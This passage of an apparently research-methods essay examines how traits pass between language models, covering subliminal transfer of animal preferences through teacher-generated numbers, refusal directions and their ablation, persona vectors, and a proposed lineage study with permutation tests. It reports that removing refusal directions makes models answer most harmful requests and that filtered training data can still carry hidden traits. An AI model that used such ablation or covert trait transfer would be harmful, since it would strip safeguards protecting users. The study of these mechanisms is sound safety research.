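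Some treated students will beat the best control by luck. In the Pythia row where models share neither starting weights nor data order, each pair and animal has 560 treated students and 56 controls, so about ten treated students (560/57) would beat the best control even if the teacher's numbers had no effect. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the count 20,000 times, each time shuffling which run in each group with identical settings was the control and finding the best control again. In that row, the real count was 5,010 out of 26,879 students, and 95% of the shuffled counts were below 586. In every row of the table, the real count was above all the shuffled ones, so the p-value was 0.00005, the smallest the test can produce.

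The test shows whether transfer happens under some settings, but not how large it usually is. The medians don't show that either, because they exclude every student that failed to beat the best control. The 0.8 points for unrelated Pythia pairs is the median of the most successful 19% of students, while the 35.3 for the same model is the median of nearly all students. Comparing the two numbers directly therefore understates the gap between the conditions.

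The mix of animals distorts the medians in the opposite direction. Transfer was much stronger for dogs than for cats, lions or pigs, and dogs make up 63% of the successful students in the row with shared starting weights and reordered data, but 19% in the row where neither starting weights nor data order is shared. For dogs alone, the medians are 49.0 points for the same model, 10.4 with shared starting weights, 3.3 with shared data order, and 5.6 with neither. Going from shared starting weights to neither lowers the pooled median from 6.0 to 0.8, a factor of more than seven, but lowers the median for dogs only from 10.4 to 5.6.

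Comparisons that include every run are safer. In Pythia, the average gain for dogs was 45.4 points higher when the teacher and student were the same model than when they shared neither starting weights nor data order. Sharing only the starting weights raised the gain by 6.8 points over sharing neither, a significant difference, while sharing only the data order made no significant difference. In OLMo, the gain was 8 to 9 points higher with the same model than in the other conditions, which did not differ significantly from one another, so shared starting weights had no detectable effect there.

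The comparison also depends on when training stops. Transfer within one Pythia model peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the numbers and then declined, while the average transfer between different Pythia models was still rising after 20 passes. Those long runs also made the students worse at predicting text in general.

### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with soft labels. The student continued ordinary web text and was trained at every position to bring its probabilities for all possible next words closer to the teacher's. A filter discarded any continuation that mentioned animals. The teachers had picked up their preference from synthetic documents in which bears, for instance, were everyone's favourite animal.

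Under this method, every student preferred the animal more than its control did, and pairs from the same Pythia model had no consistent advantage. The preference also passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some from different families, such as Pythia with AMD's version of OLMo, and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student learned more from a teacher built on a different base model than from one built on its own.

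Part of the soft-label transfer between different models has an ordinary explanation, which weakens it as evidence that shared ancestry is unnecessary. The text never mentions bears, but a teacher with a preference for bears makes the word "bear" a little more likely everywhere, and the student can copy that directly. In a version of the experiment that used only the teacher's ten likeliest words at each position, the researchers removed 43 animal names from the comparison. Transfer within one model fell sharply but stayed above the control. Almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-weight Pythia to the 410-million-weight one. Much of the soft-label effect between different models may therefore come from the student copying visible differences in the probabilities of animal names.

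When a teacher swap uses soft labels, deleting refusals from the training text does not hide the teacher's tendency to refuse, because the teacher's probabilities for words such as "Sorry" still reveal it.

### Are shared starting weights necessary?

Hadley and Gultepe state that teacher and student must share their starting weights. In their account, a preference changes the numbers a model generates through accidental, meaningless connections in its weights, and only a student with the same connections can recover the preference from those numbers. Their evidence comes from adding random noise to the weights of a Gemma and a Llama model and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the signal depended on meaningful connections learned from text, noise should have weakened it. They did not test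 pairs with different starting weights, so the requirement rests on the theory and on the failed transfers that Cloud and colleagues reported between independently initialised models.

The results from Pythia and OLMo contradict the strict form of this view, since some students acquired the preference from teachers with different starting weights. Most of the conflict can be explained. Under its assumptions, the theoretical argument shows that shared starting weights are sufficient for the student to move in the teacher's direction, but it doesn't address whether they are necessary. Given the success rates in the table, small experiments would also often fail to find transfer between unrelated models. If 19% of runs succeed and the runs are independent, five runs would all fail about a third of the time (0.81⁵ ≈ 0.35).

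A single failed pair is weak evidence for another reason. Models differ in how well they pass on a trait and how well they pick one up. When Tang and colleagues paired different pretraining checkpoints of one model, the transfer was close to a product,

transfer ≈ (strength of the teacher checkpoint) × (receptiveness of the student checkpoint),

with a correction for checkpoints close together in training, and this explained 95 to 98% of the variation in the Pythia experiments. If either factor is near zero, nothing passes, whatever the two models share. Different models may behave in the same way. The OLMo model pretrained on the Dolma corpus passed on no significant preference to the model pretrained on a corpus called DCLM, while the reverse direction worked. An experimenter who had tried only the first direction would have reported a null result. A fair test runs both directions and first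 checks that the teacher can influence a student of its own base.

Models also differ in how much of the transfer number frequencies alone can produce. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the frequencies the teacher had used. This preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer within a model in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments that shuffled the numbers across answers removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma chat models. An unrelated model seems to pick up a signal in plain frequencies more easily than one in the order of the numbers, which might explain why small Pythia models transfer across starting weights and large chat models have seldom done so. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for OLMo, where frequencies carried little of the transfer but unrelated pairs still showed some.

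The unrelated pairs still had some things in common. All the Pythia models in the hard-label experiments were trained on the same corpus, the Pile, though not always in the same order. The three OLMo corpora and part of the Pile all draw on Common Crawl. Pythia and OLMo also have similar tokenizers, so they split numbers in much the same way. The experiments rule out identical starting weights, data order, corpus, size and architecture as requirements, one or two at a time. But models that had learned the same associations between numbers and animals from the same web pages could still pass on a preference through those associations, which would be a form of shared lineage through documents.

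Separating shared lineage from convergent learning would take models with different starting weights, pretrained on sources that share no documents, such as two languages or two periods. If a preference still passed through numbers in both directions, and more strongly than chance across many settings, a common ancestor would no longer be a plausible explanation for that transfer. The same experiment on refusal would be harder because refusal is harder to measure than a favourite animal. Even for animals, Tang and colleagues found that two teachers with equally strong preferences could pass on very different amounts. Placing the statements about bears at the start of the teacher's training documents instead of the end left its preference for bears about as strong, but its students inherited far less of it. To hold the trait fixed, teachers would therefore have to learn refusal from the same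 documents as well as refuse equally often.

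## Testing post-training features against pretraining features

Swapping a teacher or a tuning set changes the students' ancestry, but it may also make them learn less well, answer at greater length or have noisier activations, and any of these could make their refusal directions less alike. Pretraining features, such as those for numbers, syntax and factual truth, can serve as a control because they come from the base model, which the students still share. If these features lose as much similarity as refusal does, the swap probably affected the models in some general way. If refusal loses more, the extra loss is evidence that its similarity depended on the shared tuning data or teacher.

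For each feature f, the loss is

loss(f) = S_shared(f) − S_cut(f),

where S_shared is the similarity between two models that have the ancestor in common and S_cut is the similarity between two that do not. The test statistic is

D = (average loss of post-training features) − (average loss of pretraining features).

Economists call this a difference of differences and use it, for example, to compare the change in a region after a new law with the change in a region the law did not affect. The method assumes that both kinds of feature would lose the same amount if lineage had no effect. To make this plausible, the experimenter measures all the features in the same models, at matched layers and with one fitted rotation. Son and colleagues did a simpler subtraction of this kind when they compared refused prompts with answerable ones.

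For a cut in tuning data or teacher, with the base model fixed, the losses can combine in four ways:

| Post-training features lose | Pretraining features lose | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Much | Little | Similarity depended on the shared tuning data or teacher |
| Little | Little | Convergence in post-training, or inheritance from the base |
| Much | Much | The cut changed the models or the measurement in general |
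| Little | Much | A fault in the measurement, such as a badly chosen layer |

If the cut replaces the base model instead, it removes an ancestor of both kinds of feature, so the pretraining features are no longer a control. D then compares how strongly the two kinds depend on the base model.

### Correcting each loss for noise

Noise makes any feature look less similar across models. Suppose an experimenter's estimate of a direction is the true direction s plus a random error e, which arises because the set of prompts is finite. In thousands of dimensions, e is nearly perpendicular to everything else. Two estimates of the same direction from separate prompts therefore have a cosine of about

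R = ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖e‖²),

which is the reliability. The noise correction from test theory therefore works for cosines too, and the ceiling for two directions a and b in one coordinate system is √(R_a × R_b). Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, provide real values for it. In Qwen3-32B, they estimated the direction that separates the default assistant persona from other roles, once in each of 31 languages. Two English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886, while the cosine between English and Swahili was 0.378. The ceiling is √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.93, and the corrected cosine is 0.378 / 0.93 ≈ 0.41. Random error therefore explains very little of the gap. The correction cannot remove errors that recur in both runs, such as a poor translation of the prompts.

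Without the correction, D can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a cut lowers the true similarity of both refusal and truth from 0.90 to 0.70, so D should be 0. If refusal has a reliability of 0.5 in every model and truth has 0.9, the observed similarity of refusal falls from 0.45 to 0.35 and that of truth from 0.81 to 0.63. The losses are 0.10 and 0.18, so D is −0.08. Refusal appears to depend less on lineage only because noise shrinks its similarities more than those of truth.

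The opposite error occurs when the cut makes a feature noisier. The numbers in the next example are all invented. One pair of models shares tuning data and the other does not. The two models in each pair are equally reliable, so the ceiling equals their reliability.

| | Refusal | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Observed similarity, shared tuning data | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Corrected similarity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
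| Observed similarity, separate tuning data | 0.42 | 0.765 |
| Reliability | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Corrected similarity | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Observed loss | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Corrected loss | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The uncorrected D is 0.30 − 0.045 = 0.255, and the corrected D is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. About two fifths of the apparent lineage effect came from noisier refusal directions in the models with separate data.

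D combines four measurements, so its uncertainty is large. If each corrected similarity has an independent standard error of 0.04, the standard error of D is √4 × 0.04 = 0.08. A D of 0.15 would then be less than two standard errors from zero. A real study would average over several features of each kind and several training seeds to reduce this error.

Subtraction cancels a floor that stays the same before and after the cut, but it does not put features with different floors on the same scale. If the floor in the example is 0.20 for refusal, then (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 71%, of its similarity above the floor survives the cut. If the floor for truth is 0.60, 83% of its similarity above the floor survives, which agrees with D. If the floor for truth is 0.75, only 67% survives, and truth seems to depend more on lineage than refusal does. The experimenter should report both D and the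 surviving shares. When they disagree, it is unclear from the data which kind of feature depends more on lineage.

### Classifying features by the base checkpoint

The experimenter has to sort features into the two groups before measuring any loss, because otherwise the results could influence the sorting. The best evidence is the base checkpoint, which is the model as it was just before post-training. An assistant inherits its coordinate system from its base, so raw cosines between the two are valid. Three checks are useful:

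1. Estimate the feature's direction twice in the base model, from separate prompts. If the two estimates disagree, the base has no stable version of the feature that these prompts can detect.
2. Compute the cosine between the base's direction and the assistant's, corrected for noise.
3. Steer the assistant with the base's direction, and compare the effect with that of the assistant's own direction and of a random one.

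A feature that passes all three checks is a pretraining feature. A feature that fails the first check or both of the others is a post-training feature. A feature that passes the first check and only one of the others is a mixed case. Both models should receive the same prompts in the same template, or a change of format will look like a change in the feature.

### Truth and refusal before and after post-training

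Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, made much of this comparison for truth and refusal. For truth, they used the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the assistants their developers built from them, and a Tülu 3 version of the Llama base that had only supervised tuning. They computed the truth direction as the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, such as "The city of Paris is in China".

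The truth directions of the three Llama models had high cosine similarity with one another. A classifier built from the base model's direction also worked on the assistants' activations. On facts about cities, it was 95.9% accurate on Meta's assistant, compared with 94.7% for a classifier built from the assistant itself. Over six topics, the difference ranged from 3.8 points in favour of the base model's classifier to 2.3 points against it. The base model's direction was also about as effective as the assistant's own at making the assistant call a false statement true or a true one false. Results for Mistral were similar. Truth is therefore a pretraining feature in these two families, which is consistent with Vicidomini's finding that truth directions are arranged similarly across released models.

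However, post-training did change factual knowledge somewhat. When Du and colleagues copied activations from the base model into the assistant, the assistant could nearly always use them, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones. A pretraining feature can therefore change somewhat in post-training, and may be partly lost when tuning data is cut.

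Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues estimated refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The Llama base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned versions. They then removed a direction while the assistant answered harmful requests, or added it while the assistant answered harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that opened with a stock refusal.

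| Assistant | Harmful: unchanged | Own direction removed | Base's direction removed | Harmless: unchanged | Own direction added | Base's direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tülu 3 | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction transfers poorly to the assistant. The results for Gemma and Meta's assistant support this, but those for Qwen do not. Removing the base model's direction from Qwen's assistant cut refusals from 85% to 13%, almost as much as removing the assistant's own. The results for Tülu 3 are ambiguous. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing that direction had no effect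 on its refusals of harmful ones. Du and colleagues suggest that this model is simply more prone to refuse, but they did not test this by adding a random direction of the same length.

Differences in the prompts may also explain part of the contrast between truth and refusal. For the truth estimates, all models received the same plain statements. In the refusal experiments, the tuned models used their official chat templates, while the researchers made up a template for each base model. The best refusal direction came from the fourth-last token of the prompt in the Llama base and from the last token in Meta's assistant, so the cosine between them compares different positions as well as different models. The direction transferred best in Qwen, where the base received chat markers like those of its assistant. But transfer failed in Gemma, where the base also received similar markers, so the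 template cannot be the whole explanation.

Tülu 3 and Meta's assistant are separate descendants of one base model, tuned by different organisations, although Du and colleagues describe Tülu 3 as an intermediate stage between the base and the assistant. Removing Tülu 3's refusal direction from Meta's assistant cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the assistant refuse 98% of harmless ones. The two tuned models evidently share more of their refusal mechanism with each other than with their base. Convergence in post-training would produce this similarity, but common tuning sources could too, and Meta has not released its tuning data.

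### Features that are partly inherited

Refusal is hard to classify because base models already refuse sometimes. The Llama base refused 21% of the harmful requests, and removing its own refusal direction lowered this only to 17%. Because that direction has so little effect on the base's own refusals, its low cosine with the assistant's direction may partly reflect noise. Du and colleagues describe earlier work by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, who found that a refusal direction from a chat model also works in its base. If the base had a faint version of refusal that post-training strengthened and reorganised, we would expect transfer from assistant to base but little from base to assistant.

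A mixed feature can be split in two. If r is the assistant's direction and b the base's direction, rescaled to length 1, then

r = (r·b) b + r′,

where r′ is the part at right angles to the base's direction. Suppose the cosine between r and b is 0.3. The inherited part then accounts for 0.3², or 9%, of the squared length of r. The experimenter can compute a separate loss for each part, counting the first as a pretraining feature and r′ as a post-training feature. This works only if the base's direction is reliable, since otherwise part of what the assistant inherited ends up in r′.

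When the base's direction is too noisy to split, the experimenter can compute D with the mixed feature in each group in turn, then again without it. If the conclusion changes, it depends partly on how the feature was classified. The experimenter can also drop the two groups and plot each feature's loss against its corrected cosine with the base. If shared tuning data matter most for features that post-training created, the losses should shrink as that cosine rises.

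In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Base models do not reliably follow instructions to adopt a persona, so the researchers had them continue stories about a character, Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave a direction for each trait. Directions that could steer the model appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, although humour had barely emerged by the end. A replication on Apertus-8B, which has a different data mix and tokenizer, gave qualitatively similar results.

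Directions from these early checkpoints also worked in OLMo-3 after supervised tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. The earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining, so a fairly low cosine doesn't rule out a shared effect. Post-training mostly changed how strongly the traits appeared. For example, steering produced less evil and sycophantic text after preference training, but not after supervised tuning.

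For such traits, an experimenter can treat the direction as a pretraining feature and the model's default position along it as a post-training feature. Cutting the tuning data might barely change the direction but move the default position considerably. Averaging the two losses would hide this difference.

### Refusal in poorly covered languages

A refusal direction can also be unreliable in a finished assistant if the model has barely learned to refuse in the language of the prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and tested models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Removing a direction estimated from English made the models answer most harmful requests in the other languages too. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai were similarly effective. Only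 in Yoruba did the models refuse poorly, answering 57% to 83% of harmful requests before any direction was removed.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Without intervention, the model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. When so many requests already get an answer, removing refusal can change little, so Ivanova measured the share of the remaining room that each intervention used up:

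Δ = (answered after − answered before) / (100% − answered before).

Directions from English and Belarusian had a clear effect on most languages, but those from Bashkir and Tajik did not work even on their own. Removing the Tajik direction left the answer rate for Tajik requests unchanged at 92.0% (Δ = 0), and removing the Bashkir direction lowered the rate for Bashkir requests to 72.2% (Δ = −1.30). The Bashkir Δ looks extreme because the rate had only 12.1 points of room to rise.

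Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably change refusal in any language she tested. That holds for requests in Bashkir and Tajik, but both directions had some effect in Belarusian. Removing the Bashkir direction raised the share of harmful Belarusian requests that the model answered from 24.7% to 43.9%, and removing the Tajik direction raised it to 71.9%. In English, removing the Tajik direction raised the share from 4.9% to 33.2%, while removing the Bashkir direction hardly changed it. The Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, but the two were most similar at around layers 35 to 40. An experimenter who uses one fixed layer for every model could therefore report that a feature is missing when it is at another layer.

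Both studies compare languages within a model. A model's refusal directions all come from the same weights, documents and post-training, so they share the same lineage. The results are about how much text and safety training the model received in each language, and don't directly bear on lineage. Yoo and colleagues found a similar pattern for the assistant persona. The average cosine with the English direction was 0.85 for languages common on the web and 0.58 for rare ones. Only 38% of answers in the rare languages fully adopted the role requested in the prompt, compared with 82% in the common ones.

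Differences in coverage between tuning sets can still distort a lineage experiment. If one set has 2,000 refusals and another has 50, the second model's refusal direction will be weak, and the lower similarity between the two models' directions will look like an effect of separate ancestry. The tuning sets therefore have to match in the number of refusals as well as in their mix.

### Persona directions in several model families

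Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied the assistant persona in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as "consultant", "bard" and "ghost", and averaged its activations to get one vector per role. In all three models, the main direction of variation among these vectors ran from fantastical characters to roles like "reviewer" and "consultant", and the default assistant lay close to the reviewer and consultant end. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles.

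Lu and colleagues scored every role by its cosine with this main direction and correlated the scores between models. As with the Mantel correlation, each cosine is computed within one model. The correlation between scores was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second direction of variation, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and neither model's scores were related to Gemma's.

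The high correlation on the main direction is weak evidence about post-training lineage, because much of that direction seems to come from pretraining. When the Gemma base model processed the Gemma assistant's answers, its main directions were nearly identical to the assistant's. This is limited evidence, since both models processed the same text. A better test added the assistant's axis to the activations of the Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B base models, which then wrote more often from the viewpoint of therapists and consultants and less often about religious purposes. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

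Other work on several model families tests whether persona directions have an effect but does not test whether they resemble one another. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) steers persona traits in two Llama models and a Qwen model and measures how well the steering works. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a direction related to a persona's preferences steered Gemma-3-27B but not Qwen-3.5-122B. The failure could come from the models' different sizes or architectures, so it does not show that the two families lack a common feature.

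None of these studies controls for shared post-training data. They use released models whose developers do not fully disclose the tuning data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) gives this as its reason for tuning base models instead of analysing released assistants. Yoo and colleagues likewise note that they cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training data without access to both.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, come closest to such a control, but they measured answers, not activations. They asked seven pairs of base and tuned models to choose between two answers while role-playing a person, then changed one of the person's attributes, such as age or risk tolerance. For each attribute, they estimated a multiplier that converts its effect in the base model to its effect in the tuned model. Two of the tuned models,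 Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant, had the same base model but different post-training. Neither model's multipliers predicted the other's answers significantly better than a single multiplier for all attributes.

A shared base therefore did not make the two kinds of post-training change persona effects in the same detailed way. But Llama's own multipliers improved predictions by only 0.07 points on the study's 100-point scale, against 2.11 for Tülu 3's. Llama had almost no detailed pattern for Tülu 3's multipliers to predict, so only the test of Llama's multipliers on Tülu 3 is informative. A full control would apply Lu and colleagues' role comparison to the grid of matched bases and independent tuning sets, and check whether role scores agree as well between models that share no tuning data as between models tuned on the same data.

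## A complete study design with worked numbers

An experimenter can remove every lineage channel, first separately and then together, by pretraining a few small base models and chat-tuning each on several datasets. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a smaller experiment of this kind in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to find out where models get their cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, with three seeds per combination, and scored the tuned models on 32 biases. Models with the same base formed tighter groups than models with the same tuning data. The silhouette score, which measures how well points fit their assigned group and cannot exceed 1, was 0.104 for grouping by base and 0.028 for grouping by tuning data.

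The two base models differed in both architecture and corpus, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one architecture on different corpora but rejected this as "costly and unrealistic", which is no longer true for models with one or two billion weights.

### Eighteen models and their pairs

The experimenter prepares three corpora of equal size. Corpora A1 and A2 are disjoint halves of web text collected before late 2022, split by website. Corpus B comes from a different source, such as books and newspapers from an earlier period. The experimenter then trains two base models on each corpus, six in total, using the same architecture and tokenizer but different seeds.

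The experimenter then tunes a fresh copy of every base on each of three sets: conversations that people wrote, answers from teacher 1, and answers from teacher 2. The sets share no prompts but contain the same number and mix of refusals. This gives 18 models, which form 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs.

Each of the six bases has three tuned copies, which form three pairs, so 18 pairs share a base. Each tuning set has six models, which form 15 pairs, so 45 pairs share a tuning set. The other 90 pairs share neither. The last two groups split further by corpus, because three of the 15 pairs of bases have the same corpus and the other 12 have different ones.

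| What the two models share | Same corpus, new seed | A1 with A2 | A1 or A2 with B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning set only | 9 | 12 | 24 | 45 |
| Neither base nor tuning set | 18 | 24 | 48 | 90 |

So 36 of the 45 pairs and 72 of the 90 involve different corpora, but only 24 and 48 involve different sources.

No pair in this grid shares both a base and a tuning set. Repeating one tuning run per base with another seed adds six such pairs, which show how similar two models can get. They also help estimate the interaction between base and tuning set, which may be large. For example, in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short moral reflections into pretraining documents to make the later assistant better aligned. The benefit shrank when the tuning answers did not match the persona in the reflections.

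Every pair gets one score for refusal and one for factual truth, the pretraining feature that serves as a control. Each score is the noise-corrected cosine between the two models' directions after a rotation fitted on neutral text.

### Why 153 pairs are not 153 observations

Each model appears in 17 pairs, so one bad tuning run lowers 17 scores. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) describes the same problem in studies of international conflict, where a new leader in one country can affect its relations with every other country. Treating the pairs as independent can make confidence intervals far too narrow. Aronow and colleagues derived standard errors that allow for pairs that share a member, but in their simulations these were reliable with about 50 to 100 units, and the grid has only 18 models. The models are not independent either, because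 they come from six pretraining runs.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studied agents that write notes to a store and read them back. It ran five models on each of nine seeds, with a different topic for each seed. Runs with the same seed had a correlation of 0.69, so the 45 runs carried only as much information as 45 / (1 + 4 × 0.69), or about 12, independent ones. The choice of model had seemed to explain 94.4% of the variation with three seeds, but it explained 14.2% with nine. The study concluded that it should have used more seeds instead of more models.

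The same formula applies to any score measured on a single model, such as its refusal rate. If the scores of the three tuned copies of a base also had a correlation of 0.69, the 18 models would carry as much information as about 7.6 independent ones (18 / (1 + 2 × 0.69)).

### Shuffling tuning labels within each base

A permutation test avoids the need for standard errors. The quadratic assignment procedure, which *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) describes, shuffles the rows and columns of a similarity table together. It therefore moves whole models and never single pairs, and each model keeps its own 17 scores. In the grid, the test works as follows:

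1. Compute the tuning effect E, which is the average score of the 45 pairs that share only a tuning set minus the average of the 90 that share neither.
2. Within each base, reassign the labels "human", "teacher 1" and "teacher 2" among its three models, leaving all scores unchanged.
3. Recompute E with the new labels.
4. Repeat for every possible arrangement. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, in which E is at least as large as the real value.

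If the tuning set makes no difference, the three models on one base are interchangeable, and the real labels should not give an unusually large E. Models on different bases are not interchangeable, so the experimenter shuffles labels only within the group of models on each base. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) calls such a group an exchangeability block and counts the permitted arrangements by multiplying across blocks. Three labels have six orders, so six bases allow 6⁶ = 46,656 arrangements. Renaming the sets in the same way on every base does not change E, so only 46,656 / 6 = 7,776 arrangements are distinct. The experimenter can cover them all by fixing the labels on one base and trying every order on the other five.

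The smallest possible p-value is 1/7,776, or about 0.0001. Shuffling all 18 labels freely would give about 2.9 million distinct arrangements, but many would be impossible under the design, such as one that puts the human label on all three copies of a base. Winkler and colleagues warn that restricting the shuffles can reduce power, but 7,776 arrangements are enough for a test at the 0.05 level.

The grid is also balanced, since each model appears in five of the 45 pairs and ten of the 90, a weight of one ninth in both averages. A model that happens to resemble all the others therefore raises both averages equally and leaves E unchanged. If one tuned copy fails, the experimenter should drop all three copies of that base to keep the grid balanced.

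The test can give a significant result if the tuning sets differ in any way, including in how noisy their models are. *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression* (2026) points out that exact shuffling does not by itself make a test valid if the statistic also depends on other unknown quantities, which here include noise. Suppose every pair has a true similarity of 0.80, and the reliabilities of the three sets' models are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.56. Without correction, pairs that share a set average 0.63 and other pairs 0.62. This gap comes entirely from one set's noisier models, but with 7,776 arrangements it could be statistically significant. The experimenter should therefore correct the scores for noise before the test and require a minimum effect size.

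Testing for a corpus effect requires permuting whole bases, because the three copies of a base share one corpus. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this whole-block exchangeability. Six bases can form three same-corpus pairs in only 15 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or 0.067, and the design cannot detect a corpus effect at the 0.05 level. A third seed per corpus gives nine bases, 280 possible groupings and a smallest p-value of 0.004, but requires 50% more pretraining.

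### What three tuning sets cannot show about teachers

A small p-value would show that these three sets shape refusal differently, but with only two teachers, the grid cannot show what teachers do in general. *Bioacoustic Field Research* describes the same limit in experiments that play recorded calls to animals. If 40 animals hear two recordings, each meant to represent a type of call, the conclusions apply only to those two recordings, not to the call types. In brain imaging, ignoring this limit is called the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy (*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*).

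Adding bases does not make up for having only two teachers. According to *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, when all participants respond to the same stimuli, adding participants raises power only up to a maximum that depends on the sample of stimuli. In the grid, bases correspond to participants and teachers to stimuli. Suppose the effect of sharing a teacher varies between teachers with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average over two teachers then has a standard error of at least 0.10 / √2, or 0.07, however many bases there are. With eight teachers, the minimum is 0.035. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as descriptive, and the same caution applies to a study with two teachers.

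A second response set from each teacher, written for new prompts, separates the effect of sharing a teacher from the effect of sharing its exact answers. In the basic grid, two students of teacher 1 always share both. Students trained on different response sets from the same teacher share the teacher but no documents. Two response sets per teacher and one human set make 30 models. Among their 435 pairs, 60 have different bases and share only a teacher. Suppose refusal similarity is 0.70 for these pairs, 0.72 for pairs trained on the same answers, and 0.50 for pairs that share neither teacher nor answers. Most of the increase over 0.50 would then come from the teacher's general habits, and very little from particular documents.

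*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) shows that students can pick up small differences between teachers, though its models classify internet traffic, not language. The study preregistered one teacher swap and later added runs with other teachers. Two of the added teachers differed only in their random seed, yet students trained on their soft labels followed their own teacher more than the other, by 0.022 and 0.019. For a teacher with a different architecture, the shift was 0.043. A student trained only on the teacher's top choices showed no measurable preference. Chat-tuning on text also does not give the student the teacher's probabilities, so a weak teacher effect in the grid would not rule out a stronger one with soft labels.

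Teachers can pass on traits unrelated to refusal. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* trained students of several teachers on the same base models, and students mostly reproduced their own teacher's grammatical patterns. The researchers also looked for patterns that remained after they removed format markers, such as Qwen's reasoning tags. The grid needs the same clean-up before tuning, or the markers could make students of one teacher look alike.

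### Decision rules to register beforehand

The rules need a smallest difference worth detecting, and 0.10 is a reasonable choice for refusal. *RAS* showed that changing only the prompts can account for a difference of about 0.06. Differences of 0.02, like those between the twin teachers, may be real but would explain little of the similarity between assistants.

The rules use three quantities. E is the tuning effect from the permutation test. D is the difference of differences, E for refusal minus E for truth. V is the surviving share for refusal when two models share neither a base, a pretraining source nor a tuning set. The experimenter registers these rules before training:

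1. There is no verdict if either feature has a reliability below 0.5, or if E for truth is 0.10 or more. In the second case, the change of tuning set affected the models in general.
2. Shared tuning data contribute to the similarity of refusal if D is at least 0.10 and its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value comes from the same shuffles, with D recomputed each time.
3. A result that rules out an E of 0.10 for refusal counts against shared tuning data. To check this, the experimenter subtracts 0.10 from the refusal scores of the 45 pairs that share only a tuning set and repeats the test. If at most 5% of arrangements give an E as low as the real one, an effect of 0.10 is implausible.
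4. A V below 20% for both of corpus B's bases counts against convergent learning.
5. A V above 40% for both bases supports convergent learning, as long as the students of the two teachers are not 0.10 closer to each other than to the human-taught models. A larger gap would suggest that the teachers have a common ancestor.
6. Any other result is undecided.

Rule 3 assumes that sharing a tuning set adds the same amount to every pair. V has no significance test because corpus B has only two bases, so the rules require both bases to agree.

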